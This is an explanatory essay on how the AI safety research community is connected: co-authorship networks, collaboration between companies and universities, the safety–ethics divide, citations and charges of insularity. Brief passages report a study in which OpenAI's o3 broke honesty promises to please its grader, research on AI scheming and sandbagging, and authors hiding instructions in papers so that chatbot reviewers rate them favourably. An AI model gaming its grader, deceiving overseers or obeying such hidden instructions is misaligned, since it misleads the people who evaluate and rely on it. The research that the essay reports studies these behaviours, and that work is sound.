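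The choice of formula doesn't affect density or the giant component, which depend only on whether a tie exists, but it could change who appears central. When Newman measured weighted distances, he treated a tie with half the weight as twice as long. By that rule, his formula makes a tie from a 100-author paper about 25 times as long as one from a five-author paper, while the students' formula makes it only five times as long. Under the students' formula, a shortest path is therefore more likely to run through a company paper with many authors who never spoke to each other. The students don't say whether they used the weights when they calculated betweenness.

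Long author lists also raise clustering, because all the co-authors on a paper have ties to one another. Newman estimated that papers with three or more authors explained only about half the clustering in his networks. People who share a collaborator or an institution also tend to work together. Zollman's six-person networks did worse when they had more clustering, but in his model people share results across every tie, while strangers on a long author list may share none.

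### Is a giant component unusual?

Newman's figures describe co-authorship in ordinary sciences. He built his networks from databases of physics, biomedicine and computer science papers from 1995 to 1999. The densities in the table are calculated from his counts of authors and collaborators.

| | Authors | Authors per paper | Co-authors per person | Density | Giant component | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
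| Biomedicine | 1,520,251 | 3.8 | 18.1 | 0.001% | 93% | 4.6 |
| Physics preprints | 52,909 | 2.5 | 9.7 | 0.02% | 85% | 5.9 |
| High-energy physics | 56,627 | 9.0 | 173 | 0.3% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Computer science | 11,994 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.03% | 57% | 9.7 |
| AI safety, 200 papers | 1,815 | At least 9.1 | At least 8.1 | At least 0.45% | Over 95% | Not published |

Biomedicine is the clearest example of a network that is mostly connected but not densely connected. About 93% of its 1.5 million authors belonged to one component, but only about one possible pair in 84,000 had written a paper together. Computer science had the smallest giant component, but its database took preprints from only about 160 participating institutions, so many ties were missing.

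AI safety has the largest share of authors in one component, but several features of the sample make that result more likely. The students looked for papers by prominent people, the author lists are long, and the papers cover 11 years. Newman chose a short period partly because people enter and leave a profession, and he wanted a network that stayed roughly the same. Two people who wrote a paper together in 2016 still have a tie in the students' network, even if one left the field in 2018. A five-year version would probably have a smaller giant component and would better show who can learn from whom now.

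Some of the higher density also comes from size, because the students' network is much smaller than any of Newman's. A group of 1,815 people who averaged 3.6 co-authors each, as in Newman's computer science network, would have a density of 0.2%. The alignment authors average at least twice that many co-authors, but their author lists are also about four times as long.

High-energy physics may be the best comparison for alignment research, since its papers had nine authors on average. Its researchers averaged 173 co-authors each. Newman doubted that anyone could know so many colleagues well, and he questioned whether the co-authorship network described the real community at all.

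In general, though, he thought a large giant component was good for science, because discoveries wouldn't have far to travel to reach the people who could use them. Zollman's model gives a reason to be less sure of this, at least when the result that spreads is misleading.

Newman also noticed that the shortest path of joint papers between Duncan Watts and László Barabási, who both study networks and know each other's work, ran partly through research on other subjects. He took this as a good sign, because people from different scientific camps are more likely to form independent opinions. The students included only papers on AI safety, so their network leaves out most such paths. Two alignment researchers could look close because they share a safety paper, even if they have spent most of their careers in unrelated fields.

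### Are the big companies insular?

The students also drew a network of institutions. Two institutions have a tie if their staff wrote a paper together, with weight

$$\ln(1 + ab)$$

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each. A ten-author paper therefore creates a tie of 3.3 if each institution supplied five people, and 2.3 if one supplied nine. The giant component here contains 95.6% of the institutions, or about 347 of 363.

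Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more of the papers than any other institutions, yet they rank well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality. An institution scores high on this measure if it has strong ties to others that also score high. The students concluded that the companies' research was more insular. This is reasonable, because even an influential paper adds nothing to Anthropic's ties with other institutions if it was written entirely inside Anthropic.

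But the universities' lead might come partly from how the students recorded affiliations. A commenter pointed out that fellowships publish a large amount of safety research and draw their mentors from other institutions. A fellow may also list the university where they are doing a doctorate, even for work done with a company mentor, and the paper would then count as a university paper. The students agreed that this could inflate the universities' position and said they would check how many of their authors had links to fellowships.

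Companies and universities also write together less than chance would predict in AI research generally. To measure this, Maganur and Kejriwal compared the share of papers with authors from both sectors to the share they would expect if authors teamed up at random. If a proportion *p* of authors work at universities and the rest at companies, a random team of *k* people includes both with probability

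$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

If three-quarters of authors were at universities and teams formed at random, for example, 76% of five-person teams would be mixed, with members from both inside and outside universities. In most months from 2021 to 2025, 15 to 25% of the preprints were mixed. After adjusting for the real team sizes, Maganur and Kejriwal found that mixed papers were typically 0.23 to 0.37 times as common as under random mixing. When they corrected for authors with unknown affiliations, the range rose to 0.33 to 0.47. The ratio showed no lasting trend towards random mixing.

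Random mixing is a high standard, since most people write papers with their own colleagues. The index also can't show which side avoids joint work, because a missing joint paper counts equally against companies and universities. Still, it suggests that low collaboration between sectors isn't unique to safety research. The students could calculate the same index for their 200 papers to see whether safety teams mix more or less than other AI teams.

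### Two joint papers from 2026

Some company researchers publish with outsiders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) had eight authors, who came from Apollo Research and OpenAI. They tested whether training teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. To do this, they taught copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded and watched whether the copies behaved differently.

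The difference grew during training. A late version of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The collaboration mattered because the experiment used intermediate versions from an OpenAI training run, and an outsider can't run such an experiment on a finished public model. The joint project therefore gave people at Apollo evidence they couldn't have got from OpenAI's papers, and they saw it before anyone outside the project did. This is very close to a tie in Zollman's model.

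Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, connects more organisations. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. Four of its seven authors are from Apollo, and the other three are from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Fifteen of the 21 ties between the authors link people at different organisations, including one between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors.

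A reader of the students' map of institutions noted that OpenAI stood apart from Anthropic and DeepMind, which were each near a university. OpenAI staff helped write both of these papers, so OpenAI's position may be changing. Or the map may never have shown OpenAI's closest partners well, because 200 papers over 11 years include few from any one partnership.

Two papers can't show how often companies work with outsiders, especially since Apollo is the main partner in both. A company that worked closely with Apollo but published nearly everything else alone would have a few strong ties and still rank far below a university whose staff write with dozens of other institutions. To test the claim properly, someone would need to find the share of all a company's safety papers that have an outside author.

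Some collaborations also produce no joint paper, or produce one only much later. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining models during training, evaluation and internal use. They may learn of results within days, but a co-authorship network would show nothing new until they published with OpenAI's staff.

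### The people in the middle

*What holds AI safety together?* found that fewer than 10% of authors in its co-authorship network had several affiliations, but these people made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most of them had moved between institutions in mid-career. Academics were also overrepresented among the authors with the highest betweenness. The students concluded that a small group of people who move between universities and companies holds the network together.

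Of the 1,815 authors, 10%, or about 181 people, have several affiliations. If the group above the 75th percentile were a full quarter of the authors, it would have about 454 people, and the 60% with several affiliations would number about 272, which is more than the total of 181. The group must therefore have about 300 people at most.

This is probably because most authors have a betweenness of zero. If more than three-quarters of them do, the 75th percentile is also zero, and the group above it contains everyone with a nonzero score.

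The two 2026 papers show why zeros are so common. Together they have 14 authors, and only Alexander Meinke of Apollo appears on both. Meinke has seven co-authors on the July paper and six on the December paper. Every shortest path between these two groups runs through Meinke, who therefore scores 42 (7 × 6). The other 13 score zero. Each has only one paper, and all their co-authors are directly linked to one another, so no shortest path runs through them.

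This also weakens the students' finding. An author needs at least two papers to have any betweenness, and usually needs two to show more than one affiliation, although some people list two affiliations on the same paper. People who write more are therefore more likely to have both betweenness and multiple affiliations, even if moving between institutions does nothing to make them central. In this small example, Meinke has the highest possible score with a single affiliation.

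A fairer test would compare people who moved with people who stayed and wrote as many papers. The students may well be right, since someone who leaves a university for a company often keeps old collaborators and gains new ones. Alumni of MATS have made similar moves.

It also isn't unusual for researchers to be connected to the rest of their network mainly through a few collaborators. Newman found that, on average, 64% of a physicist's shortest paths to others in the network ran through one collaborator, and another 17% ran through a second. About 70% of Newman's own paths ran through two collaborators.

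### A trading zone

The students think AI safety looks more like a "trading zone" than a unified field. The historian Peter Galison used this term for places where different groups of physicists and engineers worked together without sharing all their aims or ideas. In the students' version, universities, companies and other organisations exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent.

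Part of their evidence is an assortativity of 0.087 in the network of institutions. Assortativity measures whether ties tend to join similar things, which here seems to mean institutions of the same type, such as two universities or two companies. It takes the share of ties within a type and compares it with the share that chance would produce:

$$\text{assortativity} = \frac{\text{observed share} - \text{expected share}}{1 - \text{expected share}}$$

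A score of 1 means every tie joins institutions of the same type, and a score of 0 means type makes no difference. If 40% of ties would fall within a type by chance, a score of 0.087 means about 45% do. The earlier example of two closed groups in Berkeley and London, joined by a single tie, would score 0.90.

So institutions that collaborate with others work with different types of institution almost as often as chance would predict. The companies could still be insular, because the calculation leaves out papers written inside a single company. But the result is harder to reconcile with the students' description of dense clusters of the same type joined by ties between types, which would normally produce a score well above zero.

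Low assortativity also isn't enough to tell a trading zone from a unified field, since researchers who all shared the same aims would work freely across institutions too. The two differ in what researchers believe and what they get from working together, which author lists don't show.

A note on the December paper is a small piece of more direct evidence. In it, Apollo Research says that the research agenda and the broader judgements about reducing AI risk are those of its own authors, and don't necessarily reflect the views of the other co-authors or their institutions. People at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood helped with the work without endorsing the agenda. If that is typical, co-authors may see the same evidence and still disagree about which research is worth doing. That would help protect the field from settling on one agenda too early.

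*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* recommends that the field build trading zones so that basic scientists, applied scientists and people in governance can work together on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The students promised to publish updated networks after collecting feedback for a month, but they don't seem to have done so. The closest thing to an update is *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, the abstract of a talk for a sociology conference in August 2026, which appears to come from the same project. It keeps the idea of a trading zone and again gives the central role to people with both academic and company backgrounds. The project had grown to include analyses of safety experiments and job advertisements, but the abstract has no new figures for the network.

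### What a larger sample would change

Several readers thought 200 papers were too few. One asked whether the students had included work from MATS, which alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and from other fellowships and research groups such as EleutherAI, SPAR and LASR. This reader estimated that adding the papers listed on those organisations' websites would bring the total to between 400 and 500, and also suggested collecting papers from every organisation on an online map of the field.

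Such an expansion could move the main measures in opposite directions. Suppose the students added 250 fellowship papers, each written by four newcomers and a mentor already in the giant component. The network would gain 1,000 authors and 2,500 ties. The giant component's share of authors would rise from 95% to about 97%, while the minimum density would fall from 0.45% to 0.25%. If many mentors were not already in the network, the giant component's share could fall instead.

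The students agreed that they should compare their results with a larger, less selective sample, and planned to do so. They had hesitated to choose papers by keyword because people in different disciplines describe safety work differently. A larger network is feasible, since *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics.

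Another reader objected that the students had mapped one circle's idea of the canon. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers on the students' list. Even if only a fraction of those concern safety, that is still a much larger population than the list. Thieser, one of the students, replied that any sample chosen for a purpose reflects someone's opinions, and asked which people or institutions would balance the list.

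A chosen canon is useful for examining the worry about premature agreement because many alignment researchers have read its papers, so a mistake in one of them could affect a large part of the field. But the students' network shows who wrote those papers together, and most of their readers don't appear in it.

The students also have no comparison with another field studied by the same method. They had considered another area of computer science or a young technology with close ties to industry, such as blockchain system design. A reader suggested research on making AI more capable. Thieser thought this would make a richer story but a weaker test of whether safety research is unusual, presumably because the two fields overlap so much.

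The same reader who questioned the canon wanted the students to add citations. The students had seriously considered this, but couldn't find a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints. Citations are also harder to interpret than shared bylines, because people cite work they reject. Thieser explained that the project was about collaboration, not influence. But Zollman's model is about influence, and a researcher can drop a promising approach after reading a paper by someone they have never worked with.

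## What do citations and outside collaborations show about the field's borders?

Joint papers on alignment show who works together inside the field, but not whether its members hear from anyone outside it. Such contact matters because alignment researchers might agree too early. If they all dropped a promising approach after the same misleading result, someone in a neighbouring field might still be testing it. That person's results could reveal the mistake, but only if alignment researchers heard about them.

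### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

The most detailed study of collaboration across one of the field's borders is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions, and who should be held accountable for them. The paper describes two arguments that keep them apart from safety researchers. Critics of safety research think its focus on existential risk takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, while critics of ethics research think calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

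The final version of the study came out in July 2026. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or security. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field, and kept papers that matched at least one keyword.

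They tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also many irrelevant ones. A language model then read the title and abstract of every paper the keywords had matched and rejected those with a different main topic. In a sample of 120 decisions, it agreed with one human checker on 91% and with the other on 94%. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About a third of the papers came from the language conferences.

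Each paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that come from the safety list. Papers that score 1 count as safety, those that score 0 count as ethics, and the rest are mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. A single match with an ethics keyword, such as "misinformation", is enough to move a safety paper into the mixed group.

Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way, by combining each person's papers. They then built a co-authorship network from the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Of these, 1,233 had matched only safety keywords, 1,003 had matched only ethics keywords, and the other 2,328, or 51%, had matched both.

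### How separate are the two groups?

Overall homophily, the share of ties that joined people from the same group, was 83.1%. The share was 73.5% among ties that involved a safety researcher and 68.2% among ties that involved an ethics researcher.

It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. The reason is that a tie between the groups counts once in the overall figure but lowers both group figures. For example, 277 ties within safety, 214 within ethics and 100 between them would give

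$$\frac{277}{277+100} = 73.5\% \qquad \frac{214}{214+100} = 68.2\% \qquad \frac{277+214}{277+214+100} = 83.1\%$$

With groups of this size, about half of all ties would fall within a group by chance. Applying the assortativity formula from the Columbia students' study to these figures gives a score of about 0.66, compared with the 0.087 that study found for type of institution. The samples differ, but topic seems to divide researchers much more than type of institution does.

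Under the strict labels, though, someone who has matched only safety keywords can't have written a paper with someone who has matched only ethics keywords, because their joint paper must match at least one keyword, and that keyword would count towards both of their scores. There would be no ties between the groups, and homophily would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have used looser labels for the network, perhaps by placing each mixed author in the nearer group.

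Looser labels still make co-authors look alike, because a joint paper affects both authors' scores. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, roughly half of each person's score comes from the same paper. Some homophily would therefore appear even if people chose collaborators without regard to topic. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they didn't write together.

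Roytburg and Miller compared their results with chance using two null models, which are versions of the network with one feature randomised. In the first, they kept every tie but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors, which shows what to expect if researchers' topics had nothing to do with their positions in the network. In the second, they kept each author's number of ties but chose their co-authors at random, which shows how much follows merely from some people having many co-authors.

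They ran each version 1,000 times, and the real homophily was well above what either version produced. But shuffling also breaks the link between a joint paper and its authors' labels, so the comparison can't show how much of the homophily the scoring itself created.

The border looks more open in a second network, where two papers have a tie if they share an author. Homophily was 71.2% overall but only 46.5% for safety papers, so more than half of the ties counted for safety papers were with ethics papers. A few people who write on both subjects can connect many papers. Roytburg and Miller also found that removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily in the author network to 90.7%, which suggests that prolific authors account for a large share of the ties between the groups.

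### Who connects them, and how far apart they are

The study also measured how many of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher run through the authors with the most co-authors. The top 1% of authors by number of co-authors would be about 46 people.

| Share of shortest paths between the groups | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
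| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Shuffling the safety and ethics labels lowers the figure only from 58.0% to 52.9%, so the divide between the two fields adds about five percentage points. A few dozen people connect almost any two large groups in this network, not just safety and ethics. The gap between 52.9% and 38.3% comes from how the ties are arranged, regardless of the authors' topics.

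Roytburg and Miller conclude that the network's connection with ethics is extremely fragile. Their figures show that the network depends on its best-connected authors, but not that this connection is especially fragile. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero. It also fell to zero in both null models, probably because the 100 people removed included the entire top 1%. The top 5%'s share fell about as fast with shuffled labels as in the real network, and faster with redrawn ties.

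The distances between authors give clearer evidence of a divide.

| Pairs who can reach each other within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other. The figure would be 21.5% if the group labels were shuffled, so the two groups are further apart than chance predicts, but not dramatically. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

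The column on safety researchers is more relevant to density. About three-quarters of pairs of these researchers were more than five steps apart or had no path between them, whereas the Columbia students found over 95% of their authors in one giant component. The field looks much less connected in a broad sample chosen by topic than in 200 papers chosen for their importance.

The long distances could be due to papers missing from the data. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, forum posts and preprints, so two people whose only joint work is a preprint have no tie in this network. The 2025 papers from ICML and NeurIPS weren't yet available. Dropping authors with a single paper doesn't explain the distances, since no shortest path needs to go through them.

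They left out preprints because preprints haven't passed peer review, many later appear at conferences and would count twice, and it would be hard to find all the relevant ones without following links from known papers. Following links would favour papers that were already connected, as the Columbia students' search for prominent authors illustrates.

The study also uses "safety" broadly. Its keywords include "explainability", "out-of-distribution" and "adversarial testing", which many engineers use without any interest in alignment. Most of the 2026 safety papers in the earlier conference count had no detectable link to a safety organisation or funder. The worry is about a smaller community, which could be tightly connected within this loose one without Roytburg and Miller's data showing it.

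### What citations could add

Citations can cross borders that joint papers don't, because researchers cite people they have never met. A citation shows that an author knew of a work, but not whether they read it closely, copied the reference from another paper, or cited it only to disagree.

These ambiguities deterred both groups that have mapped the field. *What holds AI safety together?* also reports no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age. A paper from 2016 with 1,000 citations has had ten years to collect them, while one from 2025 with 200 has had about a year. Dividing by age would put the newer paper ahead, but that comparison is fair only if citations arrive at a steady rate, which they rarely do.

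Roytburg and Miller list another difficulty with using citations to measure collaboration, which is that a citation goes only one way. But that direction would help show where results travel. If alignment papers often cited language research and language papers rarely cited alignment research, more results would be flowing into the field than out of it.

Forum posts leave a bigger gap in citation data. Scopus and Web of Science, two of the main citation databases, cover mostly journals, books and conference proceedings. In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched both, along with Google Scholar, which also includes preprints, and found especially little on safety in Web of Science. They warned that much of the interesting work never reached peer-reviewed outlets. Some of it existed only in blog posts and their comments, which made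 ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented.

When a paper cites a forum post, the citation appears in its reference list. Roytburg and Miller cite an Alignment Forum post in their account of alignment research, and Kirchner and colleagues cite ten posts from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the EA Forum among their 54 references. But forum posts usually cite papers with ordinary web links, which the databases don't collect. The databases would therefore miss most of forum writers' citations of academic work, and could make those writers look more isolated than they are.

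Nobody seems to have published a count in 2025 or 2026 of how many papers cite LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or a recent figure for how often alignment papers cite one another.

### The counts that exist

In the closest thing to a citation study of alignment, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected 707 alignment papers from arXiv and the 1,679 other arXiv papers that those papers cited. Alignment researchers were clearly reading outside their field, but we can't tell from these numbers what share of their references went outside it, because each outside paper counts once, however many alignment papers cite it. If the 707 papers made 20,000 references to arXiv papers, the outside share would be 42% with an average of five citations per outside paper and 84% with an average of ten.

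Kirchner and colleagues used the two sets, alignment papers and the AI research they cited, to train the program that later searched arXiv for alignment papers the team had missed. Given one paper from each set, the program would score the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It rejected papers on quantum physics far more reliably. Alignment papers therefore differed in language and subject from the AI research they cited, but not sharply.

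The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has citation figures for AI safety as a whole, a much larger field. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 AI safety articles came out between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. They averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, the averages were 33 and 16. The later figures include many newer articles that have had less time to be cited, so the drop from 33 to 28 doesn't necessarily mean that interest fell.

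ETO doesn't report where the citations come from, so a high average citation count doesn't prove that outsiders read the work. If every safety article cited 20 others, the average safety article would receive 20 citations from inside the field alone.

ETO also defines the field broadly enough to include both sides of the border that Roytburg and Miller studied. ETO lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the prominent clusters of safety research, while Roytburg and Miller would call these topics ethics. ETO would therefore treat an ethics paper's citation of a safety paper as internal to the field, even though it would cross the border in Roytburg and Miller's study.

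ETO's figures are more useful for showing how unevenly attention is spread. ETO counts an article as highly cited if it is in the top tenth for its year. From 2019 to 2024, American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which averaged 48.1 citations each. The 1,643 highly cited ones averaged 235.3, so about 14% of the articles received 68% of the citations. For China, about 14% of the articles received 65% of the citations. Citations are uneven in most sciences, not just in safety research. Because of this unevenness, a mistake in a highly cited paper would reach far more people than a mistake in a typical one.

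### The charge of insularity

Critics of the field have mostly relied on interviews and examples. An article in Transformer argues that AI safety is unusually closed off, partly by choice. Researchers in Berkeley, San Francisco and London often share funders, offices, friends and partners. The article warns that people in such a setting can mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can come to dominate the field's priorities.

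The debate about the field's borders is partly about money. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and it also pays for most of Transformer's budget. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, began as a project of another safety nonprofit and has hired people from AI companies and from funding and recruitment organisations connected to effective altruism. These ties between employers and funders don't show that the people involved believe the same things, but researchers who depend on one funder may hesitate to criticise the ideas it favours.

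AI companies also have a reputational reason to withhold some results. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts before publication and mostly commented on how the work would look. Researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review. According to another account from inside OpenAI, claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. If this is common, outsiders see a biased selection of results, however many company papers they read.

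The most detailed criticism comes from within the field. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend.

The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers and others recorded such moments without working out how often they would happen by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped for success himself, documented every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

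Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in research on scheming. Much of it appeared in blog posts or on social media, and as of July 2025 they found no formal peer review of any of the main studies they discussed. Some experiments lacked a useful comparison. In one, a model gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects after researchers told it to, which may show only that the model follows instructions.

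They also wrote that most papers that report scheming come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. They suggested that these authors' worry about AI may make them too ready to see bad intentions in a model's behaviour, and that their colleagues may not challenge them.

Summerfield and colleagues don't say how much the authors overlap, though anyone could count it from the papers. The count would need to be compared with counts for other new topics, because nearly every new topic begins with a few people who write together. Summerfield and colleagues wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously, and they praised the field for releasing its data and code.

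One researcher replied that comparisons matter less in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. A single failure is enough to disprove a developer's belief that a model always follows its rules, but it can't show how often the model would fail in ordinary use, which is what Summerfield and colleagues were asking about. Some later work has the kind of comparison they wanted. In the July 2026 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, for example, the copies of the model differed in what they believed about the grader.

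After Terrace published his negative results on ape language, funders withdrew from the whole area. Summerfield and colleagues think he was right. But if he had been wrong, few people would have had the money to show it, and the error might have lasted as long as the one about ulcers.

### Language researchers and interpretability

The charge is most specific about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network. Researchers in natural language processing had studied the insides of language models for years before many newcomers arrived from the alignment community. According to Transformer, some of these earlier researchers complain that the newcomers don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods.

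Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and some funders. But part of the interest came from supply and demand within universities. In a 2024 paper, the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why language researchers were taking up the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

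This complaint would be fairly easy to test. Someone could sample interpretability papers and forum posts from alignment researchers, ask language researchers to name the most relevant earlier work, and check how often the authors cited it. Interpretability is the largest safety topic at the big machine-learning conferences, so many of its authors publish in mainstream venues, but they may still not know the work that language researchers publish at language conferences.

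Alignment researchers disagree about how much reinvention matters. In one forum discussion, a researcher said that they often tried to solve a problem without searching for earlier work, because the search wasn't worth the time, and that they saw no harm in someone pointing to a relevant paper in the comments afterward. Another participant gave the example of research on whether different AI systems end up with the same basic concepts, where most of the relevant work had come from outside the forum, so people who read only LessWrong would have started well behind.

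Reinvention can have some value if someone notices that the methods are the same. When two groups arrive at a method without reading each other's work, their agreement is better evidence for it than if one had copied the other.

### Why some researchers skip academic venues

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has urged alignment researchers outside universities and companies to write for machine-learning conferences. In a 2023 LessWrong post, which Transformer summarises, Krueger lists three reasons they gave for not doing so:

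- Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
- They didn't know how to write machine-learning papers.
- They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

Krueger was retelling a few conversations in simplified form, so although Transformer presents these answers as typical, we can't tell from them how many researchers think this way. The answer about already working with everyone is still the most worrying, because it describes a group whose members have many ties to each other and few to outsiders. Krueger responded that strangers might have useful expertise, and that researchers couldn't know in advance which strangers had it.

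Krueger also suggested a cynical explanation, that unpublished work protects its authors from competition because people who want to build on it have to talk to them, and more experienced researchers are less likely to find it and prove it wrong. Several commenters rejected this, pointing out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum while many journals charge for access, and that someone who publishes an idea only on a forum risks losing credit for it. One thought a simpler explanation was that people exaggerate how much effort academic writing takes because they find it boring.

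One researcher who writes about neuroscience and alignment estimated that preparing work for conferences could halve the amount of research some people get done, and that the effect could be worse if it also influenced which projects they chose. The researcher believed that blog posts and direct contact had reached far more neuroscientists than journal papers would have. A critic replied that few people approach other fields so actively, and that most would benefit from reviewers who could tell them when their work duplicated something older.

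The most common defence of posting work on forums instead of submitting it to conferences is speed. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. These arguments justify publishing early, but an author can post a result on a forum and still submit it to a conference later.

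Defenders also doubt that peer review would catch many mistakes. Reviewing in computer science is difficult, compulsory and unpaid, and some reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML has condemned this, and has also forbidden authors to hide instructions in their papers that would make a chatbot review them favourably. Most machine-learning researchers now read new work as preprints, so skipping peer review sets alignment researchers apart less than it would in medicine. Missing formal review may matter less than missing the chance for a stranger at a conference to recognise their method.

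Academics have also become more interested in the field. Krueger says most of them used to consider alignment very fringe, and Saphra says they were suspicious of it, as they would be of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have no shortage of students for it. In Roytburg and Miller's sample, safety and ethics papers rose from 510 a year in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Much of this growth may have come from academics who never had close ties to the older alignment community. If so, that community would be just as closed as before but a smaller part of the field.

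Weak ties to outsiders could even be useful, as long as some remain. The week Transformer published its article, Google DeepMind announced that it was, in effect, pulling back from part of its work on mechanistic interpretability. If other alignment researchers did the same and this turned out to be a mistake, language researchers who don't follow DeepMind's lead could continue the work and produce evidence of the mistake. But they would probably present it at a language conference, where the alignment researchers who had stopped this work might not see it.

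## Do results spread as quickly and fully as the models assume?

A result presented at a language conference might take months to reach alignment researchers, or never reach them, but Zollman's model assumes that every researcher's full results reach all their contacts before anyone chooses what to test next. The model also treats all contacts as equally influential, gives researchers only two options and keeps their connections fixed. For each assumption, the table lists the channels that seem to fit it best and worst. Nobody has measured the fit, so these are judgements based on how each channel works.

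| Assumption | Closest channel | Furthest channel |
|---|---|---|
| Every tie carries complete results | A joint project | Posts on X |
| Everyone updates at once | A fellowship cohort with weekly talks | Citations |
| All contacts count equally | Fellows in the same cohort | A mentor and a fellow |
| There are two options | A team deciding whether to drop a method | A forum's front page |
| Ties never change | Permanent desks in an office | LessWrong's personalised feed |

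### Where the field departs from the model

People on a joint project see each other's raw results, including failed runs, while someone scrolling through X sees a conclusion and a picture. *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) found that sharing more evidence per conversation can backfire. In its simulations, 100 honest agents applied Bayes' rule perfectly, and each started with one piece of evidence that was usually but not always correct. When the agents met at random, exchanging a lot of evidence brought the whole group to the truth. When they mostly met others who already agreed with them, exchanging a lot of evidence split the group into two camps, because agents who had started with misleading evidence collected more of it from each other.

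Even in the worst conditions, the average agent gained something from talking. The result held for other group sizes, and mostly held when one agent could broadcast to many, as on a forum. It would apply to an alignment office if the people who talk there already agree about which research is promising.

MATS fellows hear about each other's projects every week, which is close to a round in the model, while a citation appears only once the citing work is finished. But the model also assumes that everyone chooses what to work on again in every round. If alignment projects last six months and start at evenly spread dates, only about one researcher in 26 picks a new project in any given week, even if all of them read the same discouraging post on Monday. Some of the others might abandon their work halfway, but those who finish could produce the evidence that corrects the post. Such a post can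 influence more of a fellowship cohort at once, because its members all choose their projects at about the same time.

Two fellows with equally good experiments might influence each other equally, as in the model, but a mentor's view of the same experiments counts for more, partly because mentors help decide who gets an extension. Zollman's 2025 survey covers models in which people repeatedly adopt or average their contacts' opinions. In those models, unequal influence makes groups less accurate unless the best-connected people are also the most reliable. In two laboratory experiments he cites, group estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the people with the most connections.

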